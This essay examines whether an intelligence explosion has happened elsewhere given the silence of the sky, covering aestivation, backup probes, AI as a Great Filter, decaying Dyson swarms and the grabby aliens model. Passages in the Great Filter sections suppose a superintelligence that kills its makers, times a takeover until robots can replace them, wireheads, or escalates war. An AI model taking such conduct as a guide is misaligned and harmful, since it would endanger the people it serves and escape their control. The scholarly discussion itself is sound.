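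The aestivation argument works only if all the waste has to go into the background radiation. Bennett and colleagues built a simple model in which this is true, because its energy store can supply work but can't absorb disorder. Waiting helps in that model, but the real universe has plenty of stars, planets and gas clouds that are far from equilibrium. There, waiting helps only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up all the temperature differences within it. For example, a civilization with a uniform store at 30 K could erase about 1,500 times as many bits if it waited for the background to fall from 3 K to 0.003 K.

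This reply removes a motive for waiting, and Bennett and colleagues also conclude that the falling temperature gives a civilization an additional reason to take over as much of the universe as possible, even the parts already at equilibrium. That damages the hypothesis further, because on their account a civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible would be busy now, and we would expect to see it collecting matter. They warn that a more realistic model of the expanding universe might change the results for the far future.

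Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote that the horizons of very large black holes are already far colder than the background radiation. A black hole of a billion solar masses has a temperature of about 6 × 10^−17 K, so a civilization that could use one as a heat sink would get more than 10^16 times as much computation per unit of energy without waiting for the universe to cool.

Saving negentropy could still make a civilization dim. Bennett and colleagues point out that every operation uses up some negentropy through an effect like friction, which shrinks if the computer works more slowly. Errors, however, build up with time. If the negentropy used per operation is *a*/*τ* + *bτ*, where *τ* is the time the operation takes and *a* and *b* are constants, it is lowest when *τ* = √(*a*/*b*). A civilization with plenty of hardware and limited negentropy would work at that pace and use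 less power than one that worked faster, but it would have no reason to let the light of the stars around it go unused.

Sandberg and colleagues answer that a civilization able to convert matter completely into energy would lose little by letting the stars burn, because a typical star loses less than 0.1% of its mass by shining. A civilization that depends on fusion, however, would be losing its fuel. They also concede that some ways of saving resources would be very visible. Moving a galaxy to prevent a collision, for instance, could release 500 trillion times the Sun's light for a billion years. Any sleeping civilizations near us must therefore be content with what they already have, or not care whether their territory stays connected.

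### What machines would want

Sandberg and colleagues base the aestivation hypothesis on a more general argument that nearly every goal is easier to achieve with more resources. A civilization that values happiness can use them to support more happy minds, and one that values knowledge can use them to compute and store more of it. Even a civilization that values only actions needs resources, because every action changes something and change requires energy. Philosophers call this an instrumental reason for acquiring resources, because it doesn't depend on wanting them for their own sake. If it applies to superintelligences, most of them should expand.

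The argument is weaker for goals that a civilization can complete. A machine built to prove a fixed list of theorems would need only enough matter to prove them and to protect itself in the meantime. The argument is also weaker if a civilization values only what all its members can share, because distant settlements that it can no longer talk to are worth little to it. Sandberg and colleagues accept that contented stay-at-home civilizations may be common, but they don't think this solves the Fermi paradox, because an impatient civilization could still expand.

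In Scientific American, Rees and Livio give a different reason to expect restraint. They argue that natural selection, which shaped living things to compete, will not shape machines that design their own successors. Such machines need not be aggressive or expansionist, and may spend a billion years in quiet contemplation.

A designed mind need not want territory, but natural selection doesn't require biology. It happens wherever things copy themselves, their copies inherit their traits, and some traits lead to more copies. If one line of machines in a thousand tends to copy itself and send the copies to other stars, that line will eventually outnumber the rest. To prevent this, the machines would have to keep their goals unchanged through every generation or police one another. Rees and Livio also say that we won't be able to fathom the motives of such beings. If so, we can't assume that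 they would be contemplative. Rees and Livio themselves recommend looking for Dyson spheres and suggest that machines might prefer zero gravity for building massive artefacts, which seems less consistent with a quiet life.

The most recent dispute about motives began in May 2026, when the astrophysicist Sergey Popov published an article in the Russian newspaper *Troitsky Variant*. According to Ivliev's summary, Popov expects civilizations to become too complicated for their founders to manage, and therefore to hand more and more strategic decisions to AI. If prestige and romance are the main reasons for spreading across the Galaxy, a rational AI would give up on doing so.

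Popov's argument is plausible for projects that people undertake mainly for glory, such as planting a flag on a distant world. It doesn't cover an AI with a practical reason to leave home. Rationality alone doesn't determine an agent's goals, and if an AI's goal were more computing power, being rational would lead it to expand.

### The case for cheap backups

Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, agrees with Popov about prestige but thinks that a rational AI would still send probes as backups. He argues that once AI can run and extend an industry beyond the home planet with little help from living beings, backups would take so few resources that at least some civilizations would send them. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from this threshold.

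His standard example is a 10-kilogram probe that travels at 1% of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is

½ · 10 kg · (3 × 10^6 m/s)² = 4.5 × 10^13 joules

or 12.5 gigawatt-hours. One square kilometre of perfect solar collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun would gather this in about nine hours. A civilization that launched one probe a year for 10,000 years could send one to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years, and the whole programme would take less than a thousandth of the energy that humanity uses in a single year. If each probe then made two or three others from local material, there would be between a million and a billion of them after a few million years.

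The figures don't include braking, which adds little at this speed. With a fission engine as efficient as the one in Armstrong and Sandberg's design, the probe would need about 3 kilograms of fuel to brake. Fitting an engine, a factory and an archive into 10 kilograms is the difficult part.

Ivliev states the condition under which backups are rational as

*pV* > *c*

*V* is the value that a civilization places on its survival and on preserving its knowledge and biological heritage, *p* is the probability that a catastrophe in one place would destroy it within a billion years, and *c* is the fraction of its energy budget that the backups use. Since *c* is tiny, almost any risk of extinction satisfies the condition.

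The formula assumes that backups always work and never do harm. If they work with probability *q*, and have a probability *r* of causing damage *D*, the condition becomes *pqV* > *c* + *rD*. Suppose *p* is 10%, *q* is 50% and the worst outcome is that the probes destroy their makers, so that *D* equals *V*. Launching them is then a bad idea if *r* is above 5%, however little it costs. Carl Sagan and William Newman warned in the 1980s that self-replicating probes could become a dangerous infection of the Galaxy, and suggested that advanced civilizations might avoid them. Ivliev expects his probes to replicate only within set limits and to shut down when ordered. But an order takes 100 years to reach a probe 100 light years away, and a faulty probe may have copied itself by then.

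Even if backups are safe, a civilization doesn't need many of them. Suppose each site has an independent 10% chance of being destroyed in a billion years. The chance of losing both the home system and one backup is then 1%, and each further backup divides the chance of losing every site by ten. Suppose also that the civilization uses as much power as humanity does, and values its survival as highly as everything else it could do with a billion years of that power. The sixteenth backup would then be the last one worth its launch energy. If the civilization valued survival a trillion times more highly, it would add only about a dozen more.

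The 16 star systems nearest the Sun are all within about 12 light years. A cautious civilization might spread its backups more widely in case of a nearby supernova, but the need for backups doesn't explain why it would fill the Galaxy or come here. Curiosity, another motive Ivliev proposes, explains this better. He expects advanced civilizations to find planets with life using telescopes and then send probes for a closer look. Earth has had oxygen in its air for about two billion years, so it should have been an obvious target.

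### Can hidden probes be missing?

Ivliev predicts that the probes of an old civilization would be small, mostly inactive and hard to find. He also considers the absence of any such object informative, and concludes that probably no civilization within reach of us has ever passed his threshold. Universe Today reaches a similar conclusion in its report on his paper, but acknowledges that the probes would be hard to find even in our own Solar System.

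Ivliev can hold both views only if he distinguishes between the absence of probes and a failure to find them. A failed search of a small part of the Solar System barely lowers the odds that a probe is here. The searches so far are very weak evidence against a 10-kilogram object drifting among the asteroids or lying on the Moon.

Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* (2026) does not treat the lack of probes as a stronger reason for puzzlement, because much of the Solar System has not been searched. The article suggests using AI to look for artefacts in images of the lunar surface. Finding nothing would be stronger evidence after such a search, and Ivliev writes that a careful survey of the most stable hiding places would test his idea more directly. His statement about absence is therefore a prediction about what a thorough search could show.

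He also makes an argument that doesn't depend on finding probes. If old civilizations are here but hidden, he says, every one of them must have avoided using resources on a large scale. We could have noticed such use, so its absence is better evidence than our failure to find tiny probes. But it is evidence against loud civilizations, and he doesn't expect the quiet expanders he proposes to use resources that way.

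### If technology stops short

Corbet expects technology everywhere to level off not far above ours. This can explain the lack of giant structures such as Dyson spheres without assuming that any civilization chose not to build them, since none would be able to. In his account, the limit would be the same for everyone because it would come from the laws of nature, which don't vary with an alien's biology or society.

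His proposal competes with the idea of a hidden superintelligence, because if technology stops advancing before an intelligence explosion, there has been no singularity to hide. A limit on energy alone would not rule out superintelligence, since a civilization with a modest power supply might still build very clever machines. Something else would then have to explain why those machines stayed at home.

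Corbet also has to explain why his civilizations don't explore the Galaxy. He considers travel to the nearest stars feasible, though very hard, with technology close to ours, and mentions designs for probes that would travel at 12% and 20% of the speed of light. In his account, civilizations hold back mostly out of boredom and fear. After a certain number of encounters with others at the same level, they learn less from each new one, while their intelligent probes might still turn against them. He identifies this as perhaps the weakest part of his argument, because it requires either that civilizations be close enough together to lose interest in one another or that all of them decide against self-replicating probes.

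*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* proposes a different common limit. Exponential growth uses up resources, so a civilization must slow down or collapse. Exponential growth certainly can't last. If humanity's power use rose by 1% a year, it would match the output of the whole Galaxy in about 5,500 years, long before any ship could cross it. But a civilization can keep expanding after its exponential growth ends. If its frontier advances at a constant speed, its volume grows only with the cube of time, but it still eventually fills the Galaxy. The proposal would therefore explain an untouched Galaxy only if nearly all civilizations collapsed or slowed down far more than the speed of light requires.

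### Every civilization, all the time

Most of these explanations have to be true of everyone. If each of *N* independent civilizations has a probability *p* of becoming visible to us, the probability that all of them stay unseen is

(1 − *p*)^*N*

| Number of civilizations | All unseen if *p* = 0.001 | All unseen if *p* = 0.01 | All unseen if *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 35% |
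| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | Practically zero | Practically zero |

This formula poses little difficulty for the idea of a single hidden superintelligence, but if there are 10,000, each must have less than about a one in 14,000 chance of becoming visible for it to be more likely than not that they all stay hidden.

The probability *p* also has to cover a civilization's whole history. Its leaders may choose to stay quiet, but later generations may change their minds, or a small group may leave without permission. For a civilization to have only a 1% chance of becoming visible in a billion years, its chance in any given thousand years must be about one in 100 million. No human institution has lasted long enough to show whether this is possible. A machine that can copy its goals exactly may do much better than a government, but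 it would have to copy them exactly at every settlement it founded.

The formula no longer holds if the civilizations' choices are linked. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some law of nature keeps every civilization quiet, and that otherwise 100 civilizations decide independently with *p* = 0.1. The probability of silence is then just over 20%, almost all of it from the law of nature. A universal limit on technology would have this effect. Civilizations would also all stay quiet if spreading took more resources than any goal could justify, but the estimates for small probes suggest that it doesn't.

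Shared reasoning is a weaker reason to expect superintelligences to act alike. Superintelligences everywhere would discover the same mathematics and physics, and two with the same goals might well adopt the same plan. But their goals could differ because they have different makers. Reasoning would make their choices alike only if it also led them to the same goals, or if one plan were best for nearly all goals. The best-known candidate for such a plan is to acquire more resources, which would make them all visible. Sandberg and colleagues add that even if an action were rational for every intelligent being, some beings would not be rational.

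They think enforcement is a better answer. The first civilization to spread through a region could leave automatic guards there to stop latecomers from wasting resources, for example by forbidding them to launch self-replicating probes. Everyone in the region would then follow the first civilization's choice, so the probability of silence would depend on that choice alone and *N* would drop out of the formula.

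This works best if civilizations are rare. If 100 of them appeared at a steady rate over five billion years, one would appear every 50 million years on average, and the first could have guards throughout the Galaxy before the second developed radio. If there were 10,000, and the guards took ten million years to reach every system, about 20 others would appear during that time, and some would have millions of years to expand. The first civilization would also need to control a very large region beyond the Galaxy, since we can see the waste heat of distant galaxies as well as our own.

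The guards would also have to be near every planet that might produce a technological species. If they had to send a warning to a headquarters 10,000 light years away, the reply would take 20,000 years to arrive, and a species could go from its first computers to self-replicating probes in a small fraction of that time. If the Galaxy has a guardian, some of its machines are probably in or near the Solar System, and we have not noticed them.

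A hidden superintelligence would have had to let us develop this far. Sandberg and colleagues observe that the simplest way to deal with young civilizations is to prevent them from arising, but our existence shows that this did not happen here. A superintelligence that tolerates young civilizations must eventually limit their technology or admit them to its own society. Humanity has already sent five spacecraft on paths out of the Solar System, and nothing stopped them. But none of them can copy itself, so a ban on self-replicating probes would not have applied.

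## Could an intelligence explosion end before it left lasting traces?

A singularity could have happened elsewhere without our seeing any sign of it if the superintelligence died out soon after it arose and everything the machines built has since disappeared. It would still count as a singularity, because the definition requires only that the machines became superintelligent. A superintelligence that still exists, by contrast, would have to stay unnoticed for as long as it lasts.

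### AI as a Great Filter

The Great Filter is the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes lifeless matter so unlikely to turn into a civilization that spreads visibly. According to *Fermi and Lotka* (2018), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks of it as a "probability barrier". If the barrier comes early, such as at the origin of life, few species ever build computers and singularities are rare. If it comes late, many species reach our level, but something then stops nearly all of them.

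*Fermi and Lotka* suggests that a late filter could be the ordinary risk of extinction building up over time, rather than a single catastrophe. A species with a 0.1% risk of extinction in every century has a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, but only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a million. *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy* (2026) lists AI among the possible causes of human extinction, along with asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, and suggests that other technological species would face the same threats.

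In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) gives AI a much larger role. He wrote it before his model of the detection window, and in it civilizations die instead of becoming undetectable. Rival groups weaponize AI before it is superintelligent, and machines that decide faster than people can follow may escalate a conflict into nuclear war. If a civilization survives this, its superintelligence no longer needs living beings and may consider them a waste of energy and space. It could kill them with an engineered virus, for example.

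Garrett thinks settling several planets would protect a species, because some settlements could survive a disaster on another planet and learn from it. But AI advances much faster than space travel, which is limited by energy, materials and the frailty of bodies. He expects superintelligence on Earth within decades and a self-sustaining settlement on another planet perhaps centuries from now. If other species also develop superintelligence first, and AI destroys them before they can settle other planets, they would communicate by radio for only 100 to 200 years.

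In an article for The Conversation, he reduces this to less than 100 years, roughly from 1960, when humans could first exchange signals between the stars, to 2040, when he estimates superintelligence will arrive. His figure therefore depends on one planet's history and a forecast. He assumes that AI is fatal and does not calculate how often it would be fatal.

In Garrett's later model, if civilizations lasted 100 to 200 years, only one or two would exist in the Galaxy at any time, which he considers consistent with the failure of radio searches. However, the searches have covered so few stars that their failure is also consistent with much longer lifetimes. If civilizations lasted a million years, his equation would give 10,000 of them, and a survey of 1,327 stars would still have only about a one in 7,500 chance of including one.

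*Why the silence of aliens could be due to artificial intelligence*, a June 2026 article by Adrien on Techno-Science.net, says that a team of researchers simulated civilizations over billions of years and found that AI often brings about a "fatal technological singularity". This would be new evidence for the idea, but the article contains no link to such a study. It gives the journal *Acta Astronautica* as its source, and its link leads to Garrett's 2024 paper, which has one author and contains no simulations.

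Other researchers have simulated civilizations that die young. IBTimes UK's *Chilling Alien Theory* describes a 2021 model of the Milky Way by Xiang Cai and colleagues, in which the probability of self-annihilation affected the number and age of intelligent species more than any other parameter. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* tried many combinations of assumptions and found that those which solve the paradox tend to have short-lived advanced civilizations, while the other parameters could be almost anywhere in their ranges. Both results show that short lifetimes would help explain the silence, but they aren't evidence that lifetimes are short, because the researchers chose the range of lifetimes or the risk of self-destruction.

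### The machines left behind

*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the main objection to a filter of this kind. UFAI, or unfriendly AI, is a superintelligence whose goals are bad for its makers. The post starts from Hanson's remark that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". A superintelligence that kills its makers is itself a civilization that can spread, so their death doesn't explain why we see nobody.

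Suppose that AI kills 99 of every 100 technological species, that the machines outlive their makers in half of those cases, and that all survivors, biological or machine, expand. About 50 of every 100 civilizations would still spread across the Galaxy, so AI would only have halved the number that expand. For AI to explain an empty galaxy that once had thousands of technological species, nearly all of the machines would also have to fail to spread.

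According to the post, two common beliefs conflict. Someone who thinks the Great Filter is still ahead of us should be less inclined to see hostile superintelligence as the main danger, because if it were, many such machines would already be spreading. Someone who is sure that AI is the main danger should think that most of the filter is in the past and that few species ever got far enough to build one. The silence doesn't show that AI is safe, because AI could be fatal to every species that builds it if hardly any have.

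Some readers of the post replied that we wouldn't see the machines coming if they spread at almost the speed of light. But that doesn't make AI a filter, because the machines would still be filling the universe.

Garrett's own paper supports part of the objection. He writes that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the Galaxy, and he takes the absence of such civilizations as a sign that something stops them early. War could stop them if it destroyed the machines too. But in his other scenario, the superintelligence eliminates its makers and survives, so it would be free to expand. Settlements on other planets might not protect the makers, since the superintelligence could travel there more easily than they could.

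Ivliev accepts Garrett's point that AI may destroy civilizations, but he expects those that pass his threshold of autonomous industry in space to send out quiet probes. An AI catastrophe therefore explains the silence better if it happens before a civilization reaches that threshold.

### When the machines fail too

The simplest scenario that avoids the objection is one in which the makers die in an AI-assisted war before anyone builds a superintelligence, leaving no machine able to carry on without them. No singularity would have occurred, even if an intelligence explosion had begun, so this scenario explains the silence by making singularities rarer.

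The war would have to kill everyone, because survivors could rebuild and try again. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), by the astrobiologist Celia Blanco and colleagues, simulated collapse and recovery in ten possible futures for humanity, running each one 200 times over 1,000 years. Two, both with stable resources, never collapsed. Seven collapsed in every run, according to *Трезорът на Страшния съд*, a Bulgarian report on the study by Darik News. The future called Big Brother collapsed nearly ten times per run on average. Another, Deus Ex Machina, first collapsed after about 689 years but was technologically active 91% of the time.

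The scenarios largely determine these results, since a future that starts with abundant resources is unlikely to run short of them. But the study shows why a collapse need not be final. If a species has only a 10% chance of reaching superintelligence on each attempt and always recovers from failure, its chance of failing 20 times in a row is about 12%.

A superintelligence might also kill its makers and then stop working because it depended on their industry. Computers need electricity and replacement parts, and a chip factory needs materials and equipment from many other factories. If the makers did most of the work in these industries, the machines could run for a while on what was left and then stop. This seems more likely after an accident than after a deliberate takeover, because a machine able to plan a takeover should realize that it needs its makers and wait until robots could replace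 them. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggests a weaker limit, that the smallest self-sufficient industry may be too large to fit into a starship. The machines could then survive at home but never settle anywhere else.

An intelligence explosion might also go unnoticed if the resulting AI had limited goals. The AI might want only to keep an internal measure of its own success as high as possible, which AI researchers call wireheading. It could kill its makers to stop them from interfering, yet have no interest in the rest of the Galaxy. Because the AI would survive, this explanation has the same difficulties as any other that involves a hidden superintelligence.

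Finally, the machines might destroy themselves before they had copies far from home, perhaps in a war between rival superintelligences or in a physics experiment that went wrong. If they needed 50 years to establish those copies and faced a 1% annual risk of destruction, the chance that they would be destroyed first would be about 39%. For that chance to reach 99.9%, the annual risk would have to be about 13%. Such a high risk is conceivable during a war, but a superintelligence that recognized it would have a strong reason to establish distant copies sooner.

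Civilizations could also decline without hostile machines. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) imagines that technological species have fewer and fewer children until they die out, while their machines remain tools. It infers that machines never become conscious, because otherwise we would see them colonizing the universe. But a probe doesn't have to be conscious to copy itself, and we would also see no machines if hardly any civilizations had ever built them.

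Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett proposed a different kind of exhaustion in 2022. They start from the finding that cities' energy use grows faster than their population. If this continues, demand heads towards infinity in a finite time, as capability does in the equation for an intelligence explosion. Innovations can delay the crisis, but each must come sooner than the one before. Wong and Bartlett think that once a whole planet works like a single connected city, the next crisis may arrive before the next innovation, causing the civilization to collapse. If the civilization recognizes the danger in time, it can give up growth and aim for stability, which would make it hard to detect.

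An intelligence explosion would speed up innovation, so burnout is a greater threat to civilizations that never have one. Superintelligence would make it easier to collect energy in space, though a planet's energy supply would still have physical limits. A civilization could deliberately stop growing before or after it developed superintelligence. If it stopped afterward, it would have to keep to that decision for as long as it lasted.

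| What happens | Is it a singularity? | Why no machines spread |
|---|---|---|
| The makers die in an AI-assisted war before superintelligence | No | Nobody had built machines that could |
| A superintelligence kills its makers, then loses its industry | Yes | They have no power or spare parts |
| A superintelligence has limited goals | Yes | They have little reason to leave |
| A superintelligence destroys itself as well as its makers | Yes | They die before copies are safe elsewhere |
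| The civilization burns out or its population dwindles | No, unless its machines were already superintelligent | Its industry declines with it |
| The civilization stops growing on purpose | Only if its machines were already superintelligent | They keep to the decision |

### How a swarm turns to dust

A superintelligence might have surrounded its star with solar collectors before it died. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated that such a swarm, despite its size, would destroy itself very quickly if left untended. The collectors orbit the star separately and need guidance to avoid one another. When guidance fails, their orbits begin to cross, and each collision produces fragments that can break other collectors.

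If the orbits are random and fill a thick shell, the average time before a given collector is hit is roughly

*t* = *P* / (2π*F*)

Here *P* is the time a collector takes to orbit the star, and *F* is the fraction of the sky around the star that the swarm covers. For a full swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, *P* is one year and *F* is 1, so *t* is about two months. If the swarm covers only a tenth of the sky, *t* is about a year and a half.

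Debris shortens this time further. When two collectors collide at 30 kilometres per second, the orbital speed at the Earth's distance from the Sun, they break into pieces too small to shatter a third, but these pieces dig craters in other collectors and throw out larger chunks, some of which can. Satellites like ours would break up in collisions at a few tenths of a kilometre per second. Lacki estimates that even the strongest material chemical bonds allow would reach its limit at about 11 kilometres per second.

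| Untended swarm with random orbits | Average wait for a collision, without debris | Time for debris to destroy the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Full swarm around a red dwarf | 18 hours | 9 minutes |
| Full swarm around the Sun | 2 months | 2 days |
| 340 Earth-sized plates around the Sun | 1 million years | 41,000 years |
| 2,400 Earth-sized plates around a star like Vega | 240 million years | 26 million years |

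The plates in the last two rows would pass in front of the star as planets do, and are not meant to collect much energy. About 340 is the smallest number that could make the star dim noticeably as seen from every direction. These figures are rough because Lacki treats the swarm as uniform and assumes all collisions happen at the same speed.

A careful builder would avoid random orbits and could place the collectors in separate circular belts, each tilted only slightly more than its neighbour. The inner planets of the Solar System have survived for billions of years because their paths don't cross. Near the star, however, a dense swarm has too little room to keep all its belts apart. The collectors would have to pass through gaps in other belts at exactly the right moments, which requires working engines.

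Even well-separated belts would not stay in order for long. Planets like Jupiter and Saturn would disturb them within a few million years by turning steeply tilted circular orbits into long ellipses that cut through the rest of the swarm. In a close double star, this could take only thousands of years. A builder could remove the planets, but a swarm as heavy as the Earth would disturb its own orbits in about 330,000 years. Passing stars and the uneven push of sunlight on the collectors would also disturb the orbits.

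The remains of the swarm would not be visible for long either. For a short time, dust might hide the star and glow in the infrared. Around a star at least as bright as the Sun, the pressure of starlight would then blow the finest grains out of the system in about one orbit. Around a red dwarf, collisions would continue until the dust became a thin cloud of charged atoms. Some escaped grains might eventually land on other worlds, where they could be among the artificial specks Crawford wants to look for in lunar soil.

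If a civilization died two billion years ago and left a well-ordered swarm that lasted three million years, the swarm would have been gone for 99.85% of the time since. If 10,000 intelligence explosions, spread evenly over the last five billion years, had each ended this way, about six of the swarms should remain in the Galaxy today. The five million stars in the Hephaistos search would have about a one in 3,000 chance of including one. If each swarm instead consisted of 340 plates in random orbits, the expected number in the whole Galaxy would fall to about 0.08. The search therefore provides very little evidence about swarms whose owners died long ago.

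Some ruins would last longer. A sparse swarm at 100 times Earth's distance from the Sun could survive for billions of years, and collectors fixed to an airless moon wouldn't collide with one another. But *Dust to Dust* (2026) agrees with Lacki that a long-abandoned swarm can't avoid destruction without self-repair. Machines could repair a swarm near its star, but a swarm that repaired itself for a billion years would be a surviving machine civilization, even if its makers were dead.

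### Probes already on their way

The death of a civilization would not stop self-replicating probes that it had already launched. Suppose it had sent out 100, each with a 5% chance of reaching another star and building a working copy. The chance that at least one would succeed is 99.4%. If each new probe made more than one working copy on average, the probes would usually go on spreading, and the silence would be as hard to explain as if their makers had survived.

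Less reliable probes would die out. If each left an average of 0.9 working copies before it failed, a million probes would fall to about 27 after 100 generations, or 50,000 years at 500 years per generation. Probes that copied themselves only to replace losses could last much longer without filling the Galaxy, but they would need to control their numbers throughout.

A probe that could not copy itself would also stop working eventually, but it might outlast any swarm of collectors around a star, because it would not be surrounded by millions of other objects in crossing orbits. Lacki notes that a probe in the Solar System could remain a detectable sign of its makers even after it stopped working. A probe on the Moon, for example, could still be there long after collisions had reduced every collector around its home star to dust.

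## Does the silence show that it has not happened?

No one has found an alien probe on the Moon, or any other sign of alien machines. This counts against a past singularity only to the extent that we would probably have noticed one. Let *p* be the probability, before we consider the silence, that a singularity happened within our past light cone, and let *u* be the probability that we would have missed it. If there was no singularity, silence was certain. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a singularity after we take the silence into account is

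*pu* / (*pu* + 1 − *p*)

Someone who starts with a 50% probability that a singularity has happened elsewhere, and thinks we had a 90% chance of missing it, should lower that probability to about 47% after seeing no sign of one. If the chance of missing it was only 1%, the probability should fall to about 1%.

| Chance that we would have missed it | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
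|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 47% | 89% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

Most people don't know whether a superintelligence would be easy to notice, so the silence also changes what kind of singularity they should expect. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a loud singularity, which we would miss 1% of the time, a 25% chance of a quiet one, which we would miss 99% of the time, and a 50% chance of none. Given the silence, the probability of a loud one falls to 0.3%, which raises the probability of a quiet one to 33%.

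The silence is not direct evidence about singularities outside our past light cone. It can still be indirect evidence against them, because if singularities are rare in the region we can see, they are probably rare elsewhere too.

### Observers only where there is room

The formula assumes that we would exist to look for a singularity whether or not one had happened. But if machines had taken the Earth apart a billion years ago, no humans would be here to notice. This bias is called an observer selection effect, and it arises because observations happen only where observers can exist.

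The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* gives a more familiar example. If you repeatedly choose at random between two queues, and one takes twice as long as the other, you will spend two thirds of your waiting time in the slow one. At a random moment of waiting, you should therefore expect to be in the slow queue, even though you choose both equally often.

Suppose that expanding civilizations have filled 99% of the universe, and that no new technological species can arise where they settle. Every young civilization would then be in the remaining 1% and would find that no other civilization has settled its planet, just as it would if there were no expanding civilizations. We can therefore infer much less about how common expansion is from the Earth being unoccupied than it seems.

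The absence of visible machine-filled regions in the sky is separate evidence, because a young civilization in the unoccupied 1% might see such regions from a distance, unless they were growing so fast that their light arrived only shortly before the machines did. The selection effect also depends on what the machines do. If they usually leave living planets alone, young civilizations can arise among them, and a failure to find machines in the Solar System is again ordinary evidence against a singularity elsewhere.

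### The grabby aliens model

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) use this selection effect to explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history. If a technological species requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing one. Small stars last much longer than the Sun, some about two thousand times as long. If their planets are habitable, most technological species should appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% would appear after us, unless there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stayed habitable for more than 50 billion years.

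They propose a deadline for civilizations to appear. Some civilizations, which they call grabby, spread at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control and prevent species like ours from arising there. Once grabby civilizations have filled the universe, no new ones can appear, so all civilizations must appear early. The deadline applies whatever kind of planet a species comes from.

The model has three parameters.

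| Parameter | What it describes | Evidence used to fit it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power *n* | How steeply the chance of a grabby civilization in a region rises with time | The timing of life on Earth | 6, with 3 to 12 plausible |
| Timescale *k* | How soon, and so how often, they appear | Today's date | Uncertain by roughly a factor of two in the birth rate |
| Speed *s* | How fast they spread | The absence of alien regions in our sky | More than half the speed of light |

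The chance that a grabby civilization has appeared in a small region by time *t* grows as (*t*/*k*)^*n*, until another one takes the region over. To estimate *n*, Hanson and colleagues assume that *e* hard steps happened during the Earth's 5.4 billion habitable years. Each step, and the time left over at the end, should then last about 5.4/(*e* + 1) billion years. Life took roughly 0.4 billion years to appear, which gives *e* = 12.5. About 1.1 billion years remain before the Earth becomes uninhabitable for complex life, which gives *e* = 3.9. Their middle value of 6 lies between these two results.

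"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates *k*, the constant that sets how often grabby civilizations appear, by treating today as a typical date for one to be born. This assumes that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years. According to the paper, the date is useful even if humanity never does, just as someone on a strange planet could estimate its gravity from how high they could jump, even if they never jumped. But this reasoning only works if the civilizations that become grabby appear at about the same time as those that don't.

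In the grabby civilizations model, a third to a half of the universe is already occupied, on average, when a grabby civilization is born. If the occupied regions grew slowly, we should see some of them, and they would typically look much larger than the full Moon. We see none, so expansion speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit the evidence badly.

With all three parameters fitted, "If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilizations control 40 to 50% of the universe today, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Based on the paper's count of galaxies, that many would fill a cube with sides of roughly 370 million to 2.5 billion light years, so neighbouring civilizations would be about that far apart. If our descendants also expand, they should meet another such civilization in 200 million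 to 2 billion years.

If superintelligent machines run these civilizations, singularities have happened many times in places we can't yet see. The model doesn't require them to be run by machines, because it counts all civilizations that expand, regardless of their intelligence.

### How many quiet civilizations for each loud one

Grabby civilizations presumably start out as quiet ones. If one in *R* quiet civilizations becomes grabby, there are *R* quiet ones for each grabby one. Since the model limits the number of grabby civilizations, other quiet civilizations are common only if *R* is very large. With *n* = 6, Hanson and colleagues get the following minimum values for *R*.

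| Where we should expect one other quiet civilization | Quiet civilizations for each loud one |
|---|---|
| Active anywhere on our past light cone, if each lasts a million years | More than 1,000 |
| In our galaxy at any time in the past | More than 10,000 |
| Active in our galaxy now, if each lasts a million years | More than 10 million |

If one civilization in 100 becomes grabby, we should expect at most about 0.01 other civilizations in the history of the Milky Way. Someone who believes in a hidden superintelligence in our galaxy must suppose either that very few civilizations become grabby or that this one is a very unlikely exception. Hanson and colleagues point out that the more confident we are that our descendants could spread across the universe, the less hope we should have of finding anyone nearby.

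### Objections to the model

Mills and colleagues' criticism of hard steps, if correct, removes the reason for the steep power law. Humans are also especially early only if planets around small, long-lived stars can support complex life. If they can't, no deadline is needed. Hanson and colleagues reply that ruling out these planets assumes advanced life must follow a path close to the Earth's. An ocean world, for example, might avoid most of the problems. This is a reasonable argument for not ruling out small stars, but it isn't evidence that complex life exists around them.

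Ivliev questions the assumption that expansion is visible. If machines spread quietly, our failure to see a frontier is much weaker evidence that none lies within our past light cone. Hanson and colleagues consider the possibility that we have overlooked subtle changes in the occupied regions. In that case, they can't use the sky to estimate the speed of expansion, but they predict that astronomers might find long circular arcs at the regions' edges. Truly quiet probes might leave no arcs.

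*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a LessWrong post, makes the weaker objection that our Local Group of galaxies is so old and small that a grabby civilization born there would already have reached us. That is true, but at roughly one grabby civilization per million galaxies, a group of about fifty would almost certainly have none anyway.

### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

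Whether our existence is evidence for a crowded universe depends on which of two rules you use, both named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist in some reference class, such as members of young civilizations. Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from all possible observers, so a possible universe gains probability in proportion to the number of observers like you that it contains.

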